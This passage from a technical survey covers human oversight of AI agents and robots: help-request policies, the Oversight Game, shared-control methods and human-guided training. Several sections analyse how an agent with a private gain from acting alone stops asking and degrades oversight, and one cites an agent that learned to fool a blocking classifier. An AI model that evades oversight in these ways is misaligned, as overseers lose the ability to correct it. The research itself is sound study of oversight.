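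A simpler change may give the same advantage. The triage policy's state included the road ahead but not who had been driving a step earlier, which the human's lapse depended on. Adding the previous controller to the state might let the system learn to hand over before the traffic gets close, without changing the machine. The experiment didn't try this. To avoid retraining, it makes sense to learn a switching policy around the existing machine first.

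### Asking for help on a budget

The same idea works for language-model agents that can ask for help a limited number of times. In *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, a small language model does simulated household tasks, such as finding an object from an ambiguous description after someone may have moved it. Help comes from a stronger model or a search procedure that chooses the next action, so no person is involved. The paper showed that calling for help whenever the chance of success looks low leads to repeated switching between the agent and the helper. The paper's alternative method takes into account what happens after the help ends.

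The method first collects data by having the agent attempt the training tasks with help arriving at random, at rates from never to every step. It then counts which states follow each state to estimate the transition probabilities with and without help. A separate process reward model learns to estimate the chance of eventual success from each state.

A planner then gives 1 point for success and subtracts a price, r, for each request. The value of a state is

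V(s) = S(s) − r M(s)

where S(s) is the expected success and M(s) is the expected number of requests from that state onward. The basic idea is to ask when the extra chance of success is greater than r times the extra requests, including later ones. (The published rule also multiplies each expected number of requests by a chance of success.)

Suppose half of a robot's trips cross a snowy bridge, where a driver raises the chance of success from 70% to 97%. The other half cross an icy slope, where a driver raises it from 90% to 95%. If the penalty for each request is between 0.05 and 0.27, the robot asks for help at the bridge but not on the slope, so it averages half a request per trip. The planner can calculate this average without running any new trips, so a designer can adjust the penalty until the average fits the budget.

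In the last step, another language model learns to copy the planner's decisions, so that it can also make them in states the planner never saw. This helper decides when to ask, and the agent's own policy stays the same. These are the results on the harder type of task, with a stronger model giving the help:

| When the agent gets help | Success rate | Requests per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 30.0% | 0 |
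| At random, on 10% of steps | 47.5% | 1.1 |
| When estimated success is low | 42.5% | 1.0 |
| When the learned helper asks | 62.5% | 1.0 |
| At every step | 67.5% | 7.8 |

The helper achieved most of the benefit of constant help with about an eighth of the requests. The test had only 40 tasks, though, and the helper's lead over random requests was 25 successes to 19.

The budget also limits the average number of requests per task, so a single task can exceed it. With the penalty per request used in the table, the planner predicted 0.8 requests per task and the helper made 1.0. With a lower penalty, the planner predicted 1.1 and the helper made 2.2. If a supervisor can answer only one call, the state would need to include the number of requests remaining, which multiplies the number of states as other counters do.

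*Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* reports another problem with frequent help, which is that the stronger model sometimes took the agent into situations missing from the agent's training, where the agent produced invalid actions. An agent trained to work alone may be unprepared for the states in which a helper leaves it. Training under triage addresses this by letting the agent practise in those states.

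### The Oversight Game

A switching policy assigns control to the human or the agent, and neither can decline it. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) instead model the two as players. At each step, a fixed policy proposes an action. The agent chooses whether to play (go ahead with the action) or ask, and at the same time the human chooses whether to trust or oversee.

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
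|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | The proposed action goes ahead | The proposed action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The proposed action goes ahead | The human can replace the action or shut the agent down |

The human can't override "play". Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent settings where forcing an intervention is too expensive or impossible, and to study what would lead an agent to ask voluntarily.

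In the main version, both players receive the same reward. It falls by a large amount when an unsafe action goes ahead, by a small amount when the agent asks, and by another small amount when the human oversees. The agent can learn when to ask without access to the reward that trained the fixed policy.

The snowy bridge example can serve as a small version of the game. Under its fixed policy, the robot proposes crossing the bridge, which is really worth 54 points. A human who intervenes sends the robot on the detour, which is worth 94. Asking and overseeing each subtract 1 point.

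| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Robot plays | 54 | 53 |
| Robot asks | 53 | 92 |

The best result is for the robot to ask and the human to oversee. But if the robot plays and the human trusts, neither can improve the result alone, because switching alone would lose a point and the robot would still take the bridge. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, in which no player gains by changing only their own choice. Making the bridge more dangerous doesn't remove the bad equilibrium, since the robot and the human would still both have to switch to stop the crossing.

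### What the potential-game result proves

Overman and Bayati's guarantees rely on the game being a Markov potential game. Such a game has a potential, a single function Φ that changes by exactly as much as either player's value when only that player changes policy. Each player's value is therefore Φ plus a remainder that depends only on the other player's policy.

If the "ask-burden" assumption holds, a switch from asking to playing that benefits the agent can't harm the human. The human's policy stays the same, so the agent's remainder doesn't change and Φ must rise by the agent's whole gain. The human's value includes the same rise in Φ, so the human can lose only if the human's remainder falls. The assumption rules this out because it requires that this remainder never falls when the agent asks less.

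With a shared reward, the conclusion follows immediately because the two values are equal. The assumptions matter much more when the rewards differ. In one example from Overman and Bayati, the human can intervene only by shutting the agent down. To satisfy the ask-burden assumption, they require the human to value the proposed action at least as highly as the agent does. This excludes an agent that gains more from going ahead than the human does, which is the agent a supervisor has most reason to worry about.

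They also prove that, if some pair of policies avoids every unsafe action, there is a safe pair with the least oversight, and neither player can reduce the oversight further without making the pair unsafe. But learning in potential games is only guaranteed to approach some Nash equilibrium, and the bridge example has a bad one. There, the robot gains by asking when the human oversees more than 2.5% of the time, so two players who start by choosing at random should find the good equilibrium. If the human has almost stopped overseeing after months without trouble, however, the players could remain in the bad one.

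### Experiments with lava and language models

In the first experiment, the fixed policy had learned a short route through a grid before the experimenters placed lava at three points on it. When overseeing, the human picked a random action that avoided immediate danger, without knowing where the goal was. The share of runs with a violation fell from about 15% to zero during training, and by the end each player was intervening on 28% of steps. The agent learned where to ask by having accidents in simulation, but a real robot encountering snow for the first time has had no accidents in it to learn from.

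For the second experiment, Overman and Bayati used 144 scenarios in which an assistant uses software tools to carry out a vague request. They trained two copies of a language model with 30.5 billion parameters, one to play the agent and the other to play the human. In 30 scenarios kept for testing, the agent asked in about 99% of risky states and 4% of safe ones, averaged over ten training runs. At the start of training, both models already chose to intervene in about 85% of risky states and 40–50% of safe ones, so much of the improvement came from asking less often in safe states.

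In one scenario, a user wants a smart lock to admit party guests from 8 p.m., and the assistant has to check who the guests are and when their access should end. Under the paper's penalties, never asking scores −32 points on average, and asking at every step scores about −18. Overman and Bayati report about 21 for asking only at the two risky steps, but this matches the result with no penalty for asking. With the 6-point penalty applied each time the assistant asks and the human oversees, the score is between 10.5 and 12.6, still clearly the best of the three.

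Asking at the right time is easier in this setting than it would be in practice. When the agent has to choose how long the guests' access should last, the description it receives includes the fact that the user gave no end time, so the agent has to recognise that this matters but doesn't have to notice the omission. Oversight also always prevents the harm in these scenarios, whereas the remote assistant in Austin gave the wrong answer to a well-timed question.

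### When the agent prefers to act alone

If the players' rewards differ by a small private amount, at most κ per step for each player, the guarantee is weaker. When the agent gains by switching from asking to playing, the human may lose, but by at most 4κ/(1 − γ). With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that limit is 40 points, as much as the robot loses by taking the snowy bridge instead of the detour. This is a worst case, but it shows that the guarantee is weak in a long task.

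Suppose the robot in the bridge game receives a private bonus for playing. If the human oversees, asking is worth 92 to the robot and playing is worth 53 plus the bonus, so any bonus above 39 makes it play. The human then gets 53 points by overseeing or 54 by not overseeing, and has no way to recover the 92. If overseeing allowed the human to override "play", the human could still send the robot on the detour and get 93.

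A much smaller bonus can stop the robot from asking when the risk is moderate. If asking would improve the shared result by only 2 points, a bonus of 3 is enough, and over a hundred such decisions the human loses 200 points. A reward for finishing quickly could have the same effect as a bonus for playing.

Overman and Bayati also tested the lava grid with different rewards for the agent and the human. The agent lost 0.05 points for asking, and the human lost 0.5 for overseeing. The agent asked on about 40% of steps, the human oversaw on about 32%, and there were no violations. But both players lost the same 50 points for entering lava, so the test covered disagreement about effort but not about safety.

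The human depends on the agent having an accurate model as well as the right reward. A robot whose model leaves out the snow won't ask for help, even if its reward matches the human's exactly.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The original game assumes that both players know the rewards and how risky the proposal is. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026), only the agent knows whether its proposal is hazardous, and only the human knows how much each outcome matters. To keep the mathematics manageable, Tong assumes that each round brings a new proposal that doesn't depend on earlier actions.

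In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to pull an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is failing, but the operator can't see this. The retrieval is worth 430 points on a sound shelf and −840 on a failing one, and the operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard. Her expected value for the retrieval is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she would let the robot go ahead.

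Suppose the operator wouldn't treat a question from the robot as evidence of danger. She would still expect to gain 49 points, so she would trust the robot. The robot can predict this, and asking carries a 100-point penalty, so it doesn't ask. The shelf collapses, even though avoiding this would have been better for both of them.

If the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when there is a hazard, the operator can take the question as a signal to stop the retrieval. The robot doesn't know whether she cares enough about the damage to do so. If b is the probability that she does, asking is worthwhile when 840b > 100, or b is above about 0.12. Her initial estimate of the chance of a hazard no longer affects whether the robot should ask. An operator who ignores what the question implies will step in only if she already puts that chance above 34%.

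The robot's question can still be a useful warning even if the robot sometimes asks needlessly. If it always asks about failing shelves and also asks about a fraction f of sound ones, the chance of a hazard after a question is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7f). This stays above 34% until f reaches about 0.84, though each needless stop loses 430 points. A robot that gains privately from acting alone would weaken the signal by staying silent about some failing shelves, so the human could no longer infer from its silence that a shelf is sound.

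Over repeated rounds, an operator can also learn from accidents. In this example, 90% of hazardous retrievals have results that never occur on a sound shelf, so she learns quickly, but through harmful accidents. Alternatively, the robot can ask even though the operator will trust it this time, so that she takes the warning seriously in the next round. Tong shows that this can be better than never asking, but how best to combine the two is still an open problem. The results are purely theoretical.

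### How often language-model agents ask

Recent benchmarks test whether language-model agents ask for missing information, and many agents don't. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), agents did software and database tasks and could ask a human questions. Claude Opus 4.6 asked more than four questions per task, but only 40% of them were about missing information, and it obtained 49% of the missing information. GPT 5.3 Codex asked between 1 and 1.5 questions per task. The problem continues in newer models.

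*PersonaCUABench* (2026) gave agents tasks from simulated users who left some requirements unsaid. On tasks to find information, GPT-6 Astra asked for clarification in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while every other model asked in 5% or fewer. Of the 609 questions from all the models, 24% were about something the user had left out and 53% about something the user had already stated. On tasks to take action, agents asked in 78% of cases when the user had requested a review first, but in only 16% when the user had told them to act. An explicit instruction to check seems to have had much more effect than the agents' own judgement.

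An agent can also succeed by guessing when it should have asked. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tests agents that see a user's surroundings through a first-person camera and must pick the right item on a website. In 38 of 44 reviewed successful runs by two of the models, Terra and Gemini, the agent chose the item while the request still had at least two plausible meanings. It had received a clarifying answer first in only two runs. A benchmark that checks only the final result would count all these guesses as successes, and training on that score would reward guessing.

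An agent that weighs the penalty for asking against the chance of failure also needs a good estimate of that chance. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a small model estimates its own chance of success as it works and hands over to a stronger model when doing so has a higher expected value. The paper proves that how good these decisions are depends on how well calibrated the estimates are, meaning how closely they match actual success rates. In the smart-lock task, never checking the guest list loses 0.80 × 40 = 32 points on average, so asking is worth the 6-point penalty. But an agent that estimates the risk at 10% expects to lose only 4 points, so it goes ahead without asking.

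The right time to ask also depends on what else the agent can do. In the model of *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), several agents share one human who is available only some of the time. An agent can continue with other parts of its task while a question is pending, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer itself. Such an agent should often ask early because it may lose nothing while it waits for an answer, whereas a robot waiting in front of a bridge loses a point at every step.

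Training can help agents better judge when to ask for clarification. On a mix of vague and complete instructions, an agent trained with *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague ones and judged correctly whether to ask in 84% of all cases. This tests whether an agent can spot gaps in a user's instructions, but not hazards missing from its own model.

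## Combining human commands or observations with the agent's policy during the task

In shared control, the person and the agent both contribute to the same step, whereas a handover gives each step to one or the other. For example, a person pushes a joystick and software combines the push with the robot's policy. This is useful when the person knows which object they want but can't easily control every joint of a robot arm, while the robot can move precisely but doesn't know what the person wants.

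The simplest method, blending, takes a weighted average of the person's command and the robot's preferred action. But the average of two good actions can be a bad one. If the robot steers left around a post and the person steers right, the average sends the robot into the post. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, object that blending never evaluates the combined movement before the robot makes it. Blending systems also usually provide no help until they can predict the person's goal with high confidence, which can be too late.

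### Helping before the goal is certain

Javdani and colleagues treat the person's goal as a hidden part of the state, which makes the problem a partially observable MDP (POMDP). The agent plans from a belief, which here is a probability for each possible goal.

In their model, x is the visible state, such as the position of the arm, and g is the person's goal, which stays fixed during the task. At each moment, the person gives a command u, the robot sees it and adds its own action a, and both affect the next state. V_g(x) is the expected total cost of reaching g from x, and Q_g is the same total given a particular command or action, so lower values of both are better.

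The robot infers the goal from how well each command serves it:

p(u | x, g) = exp(V_g(x) − Q_g(x, u))

If the person's goal is g, a command becomes exponentially less likely the more it adds to the cost of reaching g. Bayes' rule turns these likelihoods into a belief about which goal the person has. Only the person's commands count as evidence, because counting the robot's own movements would make it more and more confident of whichever goal it already favoured.

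Suppose the robot is at the depot, three cells before S in the bridge example. The person wants either to reach the far side of the river or to photograph it from the third cell of the detour. Both routes go through S, so the robot can drive to S without knowing which goal the person has. A system that waited until it was confident of the goal would not help on this stretch.

At S, the person pushes towards the detour. That is the best move for taking the photograph, so the push has a likelihood of exp(0) = 1 under that goal. For reaching the far side, the robot's model rates the detour 2 points worse than the bridge, so the likelihood is exp(−2), or about 0.14. If the two goals were equally likely before the push, the photograph now has a probability of 88%.

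Solving the POMDP exactly would take too long for a moving arm. Javdani and colleagues use an approximation called hindsight optimisation, which averages the costs for the separate goals:

Q(b, u, a) = Σ p(g) Q_g(x, u, a)

Here b is the belief, and the sum runs over all goals. The robot takes the action with the lowest average. If missing the photograph loses 20 points, taking the bridge has an expected loss of 0.88 × 20 = 17.6 points, compared with 0.12 × 2 = 0.24 for the detour. The robot would take the detour even if the probability that the photograph is the goal were only 10%.

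The approximation in effect assumes that the robot will learn the goal at the next step, whatever it does. It therefore never overestimates the cost and gives the robot no reason to act just to find out the goal. For example, a robot that could display a question for a penalty of half a point would never do so. Javdani and colleagues accept this because a joystick supplies information all the time, and with a simple distance-based cost the software can update its assistance 50 times a second.

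However, the person at S may have pushed towards the detour because of the snow. In the model, the person sees the same costs as the robot, so only a different goal can explain the push. The robot takes the right route but slows down at the third cell as if it had arrived. If the far side were the only goal on its list, no push could change its belief, and its assistance would keep pulling towards the bridge.

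### What people gained and what they disliked

Javdani and colleagues tested the method on self-feeding, a task that people with assistive arms rarely attempt. Able-bodied volunteers used a joystick to line up a fork above one of three bites of food. The joystick controlled two directions of movement at a time, so the volunteers had to switch between three modes to move and turn the fork. The analysis covered 22 people, who tried direct control, blending, goal inference and full autonomy.

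The blending system was confident enough to help only 31% of the time, and took 29.4 seconds on average to start helping. With goal inference, trials took 18.5 seconds on average, because the robot turned the fork downwards and moved it towards all three bites from the beginning. Eight people never had to switch modes. Participants succeeded more often with goal inference than with direct control or blending, and ranked it above blending. Full autonomy was even faster, but it chose the bite itself, and one person complained that it ignored the marshmallow they wanted.

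Goal inference also had a problem like the one in the snowy bridge example. When the camera gave the wrong location for a bite, people tried to correct the fork's position by hand, but the robot kept moving it back to the wrong place. The list of goals included the bite but not its true location, so the software could not interpret the correction.

In an easier grasping task, ten people were faster and used the joystick less with goal inference than with blending, but they felt less in control. One person who had got faster with practice said, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". Participants tended to prefer blending, although the difference was not statistically significant.

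The method also works when the person and the robot act separately. In a gift-wrapping test, people tied ribbons around boxes while a robot stamped other boxes and had to keep out of their way. A robot that predicted the person's next box and then committed to its own came within 8 centimetres of the person's hand 0.44% of the time. A robot using continuous goal inference never came that close, but the job took 65.9 seconds instead of 60.6, partly because the robot that committed early could use a faster motion planner.

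### Taking the closest action that is good enough

In *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots*, Yousefi, Chen and Sharf (2023) distinguish blending from policy shaping. In policy shaping, the person's command influences the robot's choice, and only that choice goes to the motors. One form of policy shaping is goal inference. Another uses action values to decide how far to follow the person and needs no list of goals.

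Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the person the pilot and the software the copilot. The copilot first subtracts the value of the worst action from every Q-value, so that the worst action scores zero:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − min Q(s, ·)

It then permits every action that satisfies

Q′(s, a) ≥ (1 − α) Q′(s, a*)

where a* is the best action and α, between 0 and 1, is the tolerance. Among the permitted actions, it takes the one most similar to the pilot's command. With α = 0 only the best action passes, and with α = 1 every action does.

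A simpler version permits any action whose estimated value is within a fixed number of points of the best action's. In the bridge example, the bridge is worth 96 points in the robot's model and the detour 94. A person who knows about the snow chooses the detour. With a tolerance of 1 point, the robot overrules that choice and takes the bridge, which is actually worth 54. With a tolerance of 2 points, it accepts the detour and gets 94.

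The exact rule depends on what else the robot could do. If the bridge and the detour are the only actions, their Q′ values are 2 and 0, so the detour passes only when α = 1. If the robot could also drive into the river, worth −51, the values become 147 and 145, and the detour passes whenever α is at least 0.014. An option that nobody would choose can therefore change the outcome, as it can with the Advice-MDP's regrets.

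### How the copilot learned its values

The state s in the rule includes the pilot's command, so the copilot can learn what a command signals as well as what the surroundings look like. Reddy and colleagues trained the copilot with deep Q-learning, which fits a neural network to the Bellman equation using recorded steps. This method can learn from steps the pilot partly controlled. They updated the network only at the end of each episode because updating it after every step made the controls lag.

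The designers wrote part of the reward in advance, such as a penalty for tilting, and the rest depended on whether the pilot's attempt succeeded. This let them first train the copilot without a person and then continue training it with data from each pilot.

They used a video game in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. The pilot can see the flags but the copilot can't, so the pilot's steering is the copilot's only clue to the landing site. The first tests used simulated pilots with different faults:

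| Simulated pilot | Success alone | Success with copilot | Crashes alone | Crashes with copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to change actions | 15.0% | 28.7% | 75.0% | 18.6% |
| Sometimes presses the wrong key | 15.0% | 24.0% | 70.0% | 16.0% |
| Only steers towards the site | 0% | 6.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| No pilot | – | 2.6% | – | 15.6% |

The copilot prevented many more crashes than it produced successful landings. The best tolerance was about 0.5 for the first two pilots and 0 for the third, whose commands indicated a direction but would have crashed the craft if followed.

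Twelve people then played an easier version of the game with a tolerance of 0.6. Each landed successfully more often and crashed less often with the copilot than alone. But they crashed more often than the copilot did by itself. A copilot that doesn't know where to land can avoid many crashes without succeeding. In the simulations without a pilot, 82% of episodes ended with neither a crash nor a landing at the site.

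In a second study, four people flew a real quadrotor (a small four-rotor drone) and tried to land it with its camera facing a chosen object. Success rose here too, but this study didn't test the filter, because Reddy and colleagues set α to 1 whenever the person pressed a key and to 0 otherwise. The copilot therefore accepted every command and flew the drone only when the person did nothing.

A later system, ARAS, also uses a deep Q-network to turn a few simple commands into full movements of a robot arm. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) reports that ARAS trained for 50,000 simulated episodes and then worked on a real arm without further training. Across 23 people who each did 90 trials, success rose from 86% with manual control to 92.8% with ARAS.

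### When the filter blocks the help it needs

People often intervene because the agent's values are wrong, and the filter uses those same values to judge the intervention. The larger the agent's error, the more tolerance the person needs to correct it. If the detour were ten steps longer, the person would need a tolerance of 12 points to avoid the snow.

A copilot that takes the command as an input can avoid this problem if its training included similar cases. Suppose it has made many trips and the person chose the detour only on snowy mornings. It can learn that, after a push towards the detour, the bridge is worth 54 and the detour 94. Because the push changes the values, the copilot accepts the detour at any tolerance. But to learn this, it must first experience snowy crossings or accurate simulations of them.

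Raising the tolerance lets through more mistakes as well as more corrections. With a tolerance of 2 points, a person could drive the robot back and forth between S and the first cell of the detour forever, losing 2 points each time. Removing the filter isn't always acceptable either, since Zilberstein's strong systems must override human actions that lead to a dead end. A designer could restrict strict filtering to hazards that the robot measures reliably, and let a person override the filter in other cases by repeating the command.

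The same weakness affects newer methods that guide robot policies with learned values. *SteerAct* (2026) describes systems that sample several possible actions and rank them with a learned value function. *VLS* (2026) warns that guidance from such a function can reshape the policy towards the function's own preferences. According to *VG-Steer* (2026), these methods work well in familiar conditions but poorly where the learned models become unreliable, for instance with new objects. A person is also most likely to step in under those conditions.

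### Supplying an observation the agent lacks

Instead of telling the agent what to do, the person can tell it what it has missed. Tucker, Kuhl and colleagues (2022), in *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior*, call this human-assisted decision-making. The agents have already finished training, without any humans, and each sees only part of the true state. A person then makes an observation oₕ, and a hybrid policy combines it with the agent's observation oᵢ and its policy πᵢ to choose the agent's action:

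h(oₕ, oᵢ, πᵢ) → aᵢ

The aim is to find a hybrid policy that earns as much reward as possible. A planner can do this by correcting the success rate it uses for the bridge. A neural network has no such number to correct, so Tucker and colleagues change its internal activity.

They first train a probe, which is a second, smaller network that reads the agent's internal activity and predicts a fact, such as whether another car is nearby. If the person reports a car that the agent has missed, the software adjusts the activity z in small steps until the probe also reports a car:

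z ← z − δ ∇L(p(z), s′)

Here p(z) is the probe's prediction, s′ is the fact the person supplied, L measures the difference between them, and δ is the step size. (The published formula has a plus sign, which would increase the difference.) The adjusted activity then passes through the rest of the network, which chooses the agent's response to the car as usual, without any change to the weights.

This can fail if the network stores the same fact in two places, because a probe may learn to read only one copy, and the adjustment then leaves the other unchanged. Tucker and colleagues therefore train the probe with dropout, which hides random parts of the network's activity so that the probe has to use every copy.

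In a simulated road junction, one of two cars could not see any nearby cars, and the two avoided a collision in 86% of trials. When the software corrected that car's internal activity at every step, the typical rate rose above 99%, about the same as with normal vision. The rate reached only 94% when dropout hid 90% of the activity, probably because the probe had too little left to learn from.

In a harder test, a "parent" had to find a "child" on a small grid, using messages the two had learned to exchange. When the child was wrong about its own location, the parent never found it. Correcting the child's activity raised success to about 80%, compared with 100% when the pair had correct observations. With only one or two steps of correction, a little dropout made the results worse, and the paper has no explanation for this. When the parent also couldn't see obstacles, correcting both agents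 raised success from zero to 72%.

The method also raised an image classifier's accuracy from about 51% to 54% by telling it whether each picture showed an animal or a vehicle. This is weak evidence for probes, because anyone with that information could instead ignore the classifier's vehicle answers for pictures of animals, which can't turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The paper doesn't compare the two approaches.

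In all these tests the missing fact was correct and arrived immediately, but a real person would sometimes be late or mistaken. The method also requires the network to already represent the fact and use it in its decisions. If a robot has never encountered snow, a snow probe would find nothing in its network, although the network might represent slippery ground in general.

### Telling a model in words

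In 2022, a network trained on images usually could not take a sentence as input. Many current robot policies, including the one that Zhou and colleagues used, are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which also take written instructions, so a person can tell them about the snow. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Steering Vector* that, for language models, changing internal activity has often worked less well than putting the request in the prompt. Their method is the first learned one to beat prompting consistently on AxBench, a standard test.

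Robot policies don't always follow instructions. In *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention*, Chan and Kao (2026) asked a VLA model to pick up a green cube or a blue rectangular block, and it picked up the wrong object every time.

Changing a model's internal activity therefore remains useful, and it can also trigger a skill instead of supplying a fact. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) describes a navigating robot that sometimes reasons in words before acting. When an operator saw the robot get stuck or commit to a wrong turn, the software shifted the robot's internal activity to make it reason, and the robot recovered from 59.3% of these failures. The operator had to notice each failure because there was no automatic trigger.

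An adjustment that is too strong can make the robot worse at its task. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds this trade-off when the strength is fixed, and trains a separate controller to vary it during the task.

### Steering pretrained policies with a joystick or keyboard

When verbal instructions fail, a person can push the robot in the right direction. The 2026 methods differ in how much of the policy this push affects.

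Zhou and colleagues combine the push with the policy's finished action, so they need no access to the policy itself. Besides takeovers, they tested an equal blend and a rule that sets the policy's share of control, w, from the angle θ between the two commands:

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−6 cos θ))

The policy has 99.8% of the control when the commands point the same way and 0.2% when they are opposite. This is almost the reverse of the Q filter, since the person gains control by disagreeing with the robot.

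In simulation, the angle rule succeeded in 75.0% of trials and the equal blend in 44.0%, no better than teleoperation. One task required a long movement in the opposite direction to the policy's, which an equal blend largely cancels out. On the real arm, takeovers did best, while the angle rule succeeded in 67.2% of trials and the equal blend in 64.3%. The angle rule still has the problem with the post, because it averages the commands equally when they are at right angles. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this can send the arm into an obstacle.

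Song, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Assistron*, avoid plain averaging by treating the push as a noisy measurement of what the person wants. The policy supplies a probability for each movement before the push, and Bayes' rule combines the two:

p(a | u) ∝ p(u | a) p(a)

Suppose the policy would go left around the post with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3, and the two paths are 2 units apart. The person pushes exactly along the right-hand path, and the software assumes the push has a standard error of 1 unit. The probability of going right rises to 76%, while going straight ahead stays as unlikely as it was under the policy. If the assumed standard error is 2 units, the push has less influence and the probability of going right rises to only 41%. The real system approximates this calculation while the policy is generating a movement, and updates it about 15 times a second.

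Chan and Kao use a policy that writes each short movement as a sequence of codes, or tokens. The first tokens set the general direction and later ones add detail. When the user presses an arrow key, the software replaces the first few tokens and the policy completes the rest. In a test with four blocks, the arm reached the intended block 38% of the time when the software replaced one token and every time when it replaced two. Replacing six made the path less direct and sometimes made the arm overshoot the block.

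Seven people used this method for two household tasks. The robot arm put a banana in a drawer and closed it in 10.0% of trials without steering and 72.5% with it. The second task, swapping two sponges, requires remembering where each one started. The policy has no memory and never completed a swap alone, but people could keep track of the sponges while steering, and average progress rose from 16.7% to 93.8%. The study didn't test teleoperation, so it doesn't show whether people would have done as well by controlling the arm directly.

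Steering from inside a policy can limit what the person can achieve. *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies by Steering Them* (2026) proves that its method only shifts probability among movements the policy can already produce. The exact form of Bayes' rule has the same limit, because a movement with zero probability before the push still has zero afterwards. Neither method can make a policy take the detour if it would never do so on its own. A takeover can, and replacing tokens may, because the new tokens force a start that the policy might not have chosen.

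A person can prefer teleoperation even when shared control makes them faster. Zhou and colleagues also worked with a man with quadriplegia who had a lot of experience with robot arms. On the real arm, shared control cut his task times by 15.5% and left his success rate unchanged. He still ranked teleoperation first and rated its workload at 27.5 out of 100, compared with 36.7 to 44.2 for the shared methods. The other participants had rated teleoperation at 53.8, so the benefit of shared control may depend partly on how hard a person finds it to drive the arm.

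### What each method requires

| Method | What it needs | If the robot doesn't know about the snow |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference | A list of goals and the cost of reaching each | Reads a push towards the detour as a sign of another goal |
| Filtering by Q | Trained action values | May reject the detour |
| Probe | Access to the network's activity and labelled examples of the fact | Works if the network represents slippery ground |
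| Combining finished actions | Only the policy's output | Follows the push as far as the person's share of control allows |
| Steering inside the policy | Access to how the policy generates movements | Follows the push if the policy can produce the detour |

A planner such as the Mixed MDP already has goals and action values, so the first two methods are easy to add. If the maker of a purchased robot reveals only its movement commands, combining finished actions may be the only option.

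The methods also differ in how much someone has to anticipate. A probe for slippery ground has to exist before it snows, and a filter needs values that already account for snow. A person with a joystick and the ability to take over can steer around a hazard that nobody anticipated, but has to be watching when the robot reaches it.

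## Training the agent on recommendations and takeovers

When a person steers a robot past a snowy bridge, the help lasts for only one trip unless the robot learns from it. If the robot learned its policy by trial and error, learning from the person means using their input in further training.

The human can provide this input in four ways: by limiting which actions the agent may take, adding to its reward, shifting the probabilities in its policy, or supplying some of the stored experience it learns from. The first two work from outside the agent, but the last two usually require access to the learning algorithm.

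### A program between the agent and its environment

In *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) place a "protocol program" between the agent and its environment. The program can change the agent's actions before they reach the environment, and states and rewards before they reach the agent. It treats the agent as a black box, so the same program works with any learning algorithm.

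To block an action, the program works as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The program checks whether the human has ruled out that action in the current state.
3. If not, the action goes ahead as usual.
4. If so, nothing happens in the real environment. The program returns the same state with a negative reward, and the agent chooses again.

Blocking an action in this way is called action pruning. If the program blocks the bridge at S, the robot stays at S and receives a penalty. Once the robot has learned that the detour is worth 94 points, trying the bridge first is worth 94 minus the penalty, so even a tiny penalty makes the detour better. The robot gets no sign that a human was involved. It only observes that stepping towards the bridge leaves it at S and loses points.

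The human needs only approximate action values. Suppose each estimate is wrong by at most β. Abel and colleagues keep every action whose estimate is within 2β of the highest and prune the rest. This never removes the best action, because at worst its estimate is β too low and another action's is β too high. With estimates of 54 for the bridge and 94 for the detour, the program prunes the bridge only if β is below 20.

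Any remaining action is at most 4β worse than the best one. Abel and colleagues state this limit for the agent's whole policy, but their proof covers only a single action. Losses can add up over successive actions, so the limit for a whole policy is 4β/(1 − γ). With β = 5 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 2,000 points instead of 20.

In the tests, a program stood in for the human. One agent used pruning while learning a simple ball-catching game in which moving the paddle too fast lost many points. After 400,000 actions, an agent without pruning had nearly caught up, but its total score over the whole period was about five times worse. An agent also learned a taxi game faster when the program pruned attempts to drop off a passenger in the wrong place.

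If there are few enough states, the human can stop watching after blocking each dangerous action once, because the program can repeat the blocks from a table. A real robot rarely sees the same state twice, so a classifier has to learn from the human's blocks which other actions to stop. It must catch every dangerous action, and early enough that a fast car, for example, still has room to brake. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) mentions an earlier experiment in which the agent learned to fool such a classifier. Collecting the blocks also takes a lot of the human's time, as it did in Vanhée and colleagues' hole test.

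### Extra rewards that keep the best policy

A human can also add rewards, which is called reward shaping. A bonus for choosing the detour can make the robot walk back and forth to collect it, as in the Goal Biased MDP. Abel and colleagues describe a form of reward that avoids this, called potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state a potential, φ, and every move from s to s′ earns an extra

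F(s, s′) = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Suppose the five detour cells have a potential of 10 and all other states have 0. With no discount, the robot gains 10 points when it steps onto the detour and loses them when it leaves, whether it goes on to the goal or back to S, so a round trip earns no bonus.

Over a complete trip, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel out. If every final state has a potential of 0, the extra rewards on every route add up to −φ of the starting state, so the ranking of policies stays the same. This also holds with discounting. It holds when the potentials change during training too, provided the extra reward for each move uses the old state's potential when the agent leaves it and the new state's potential when the agent arrives.

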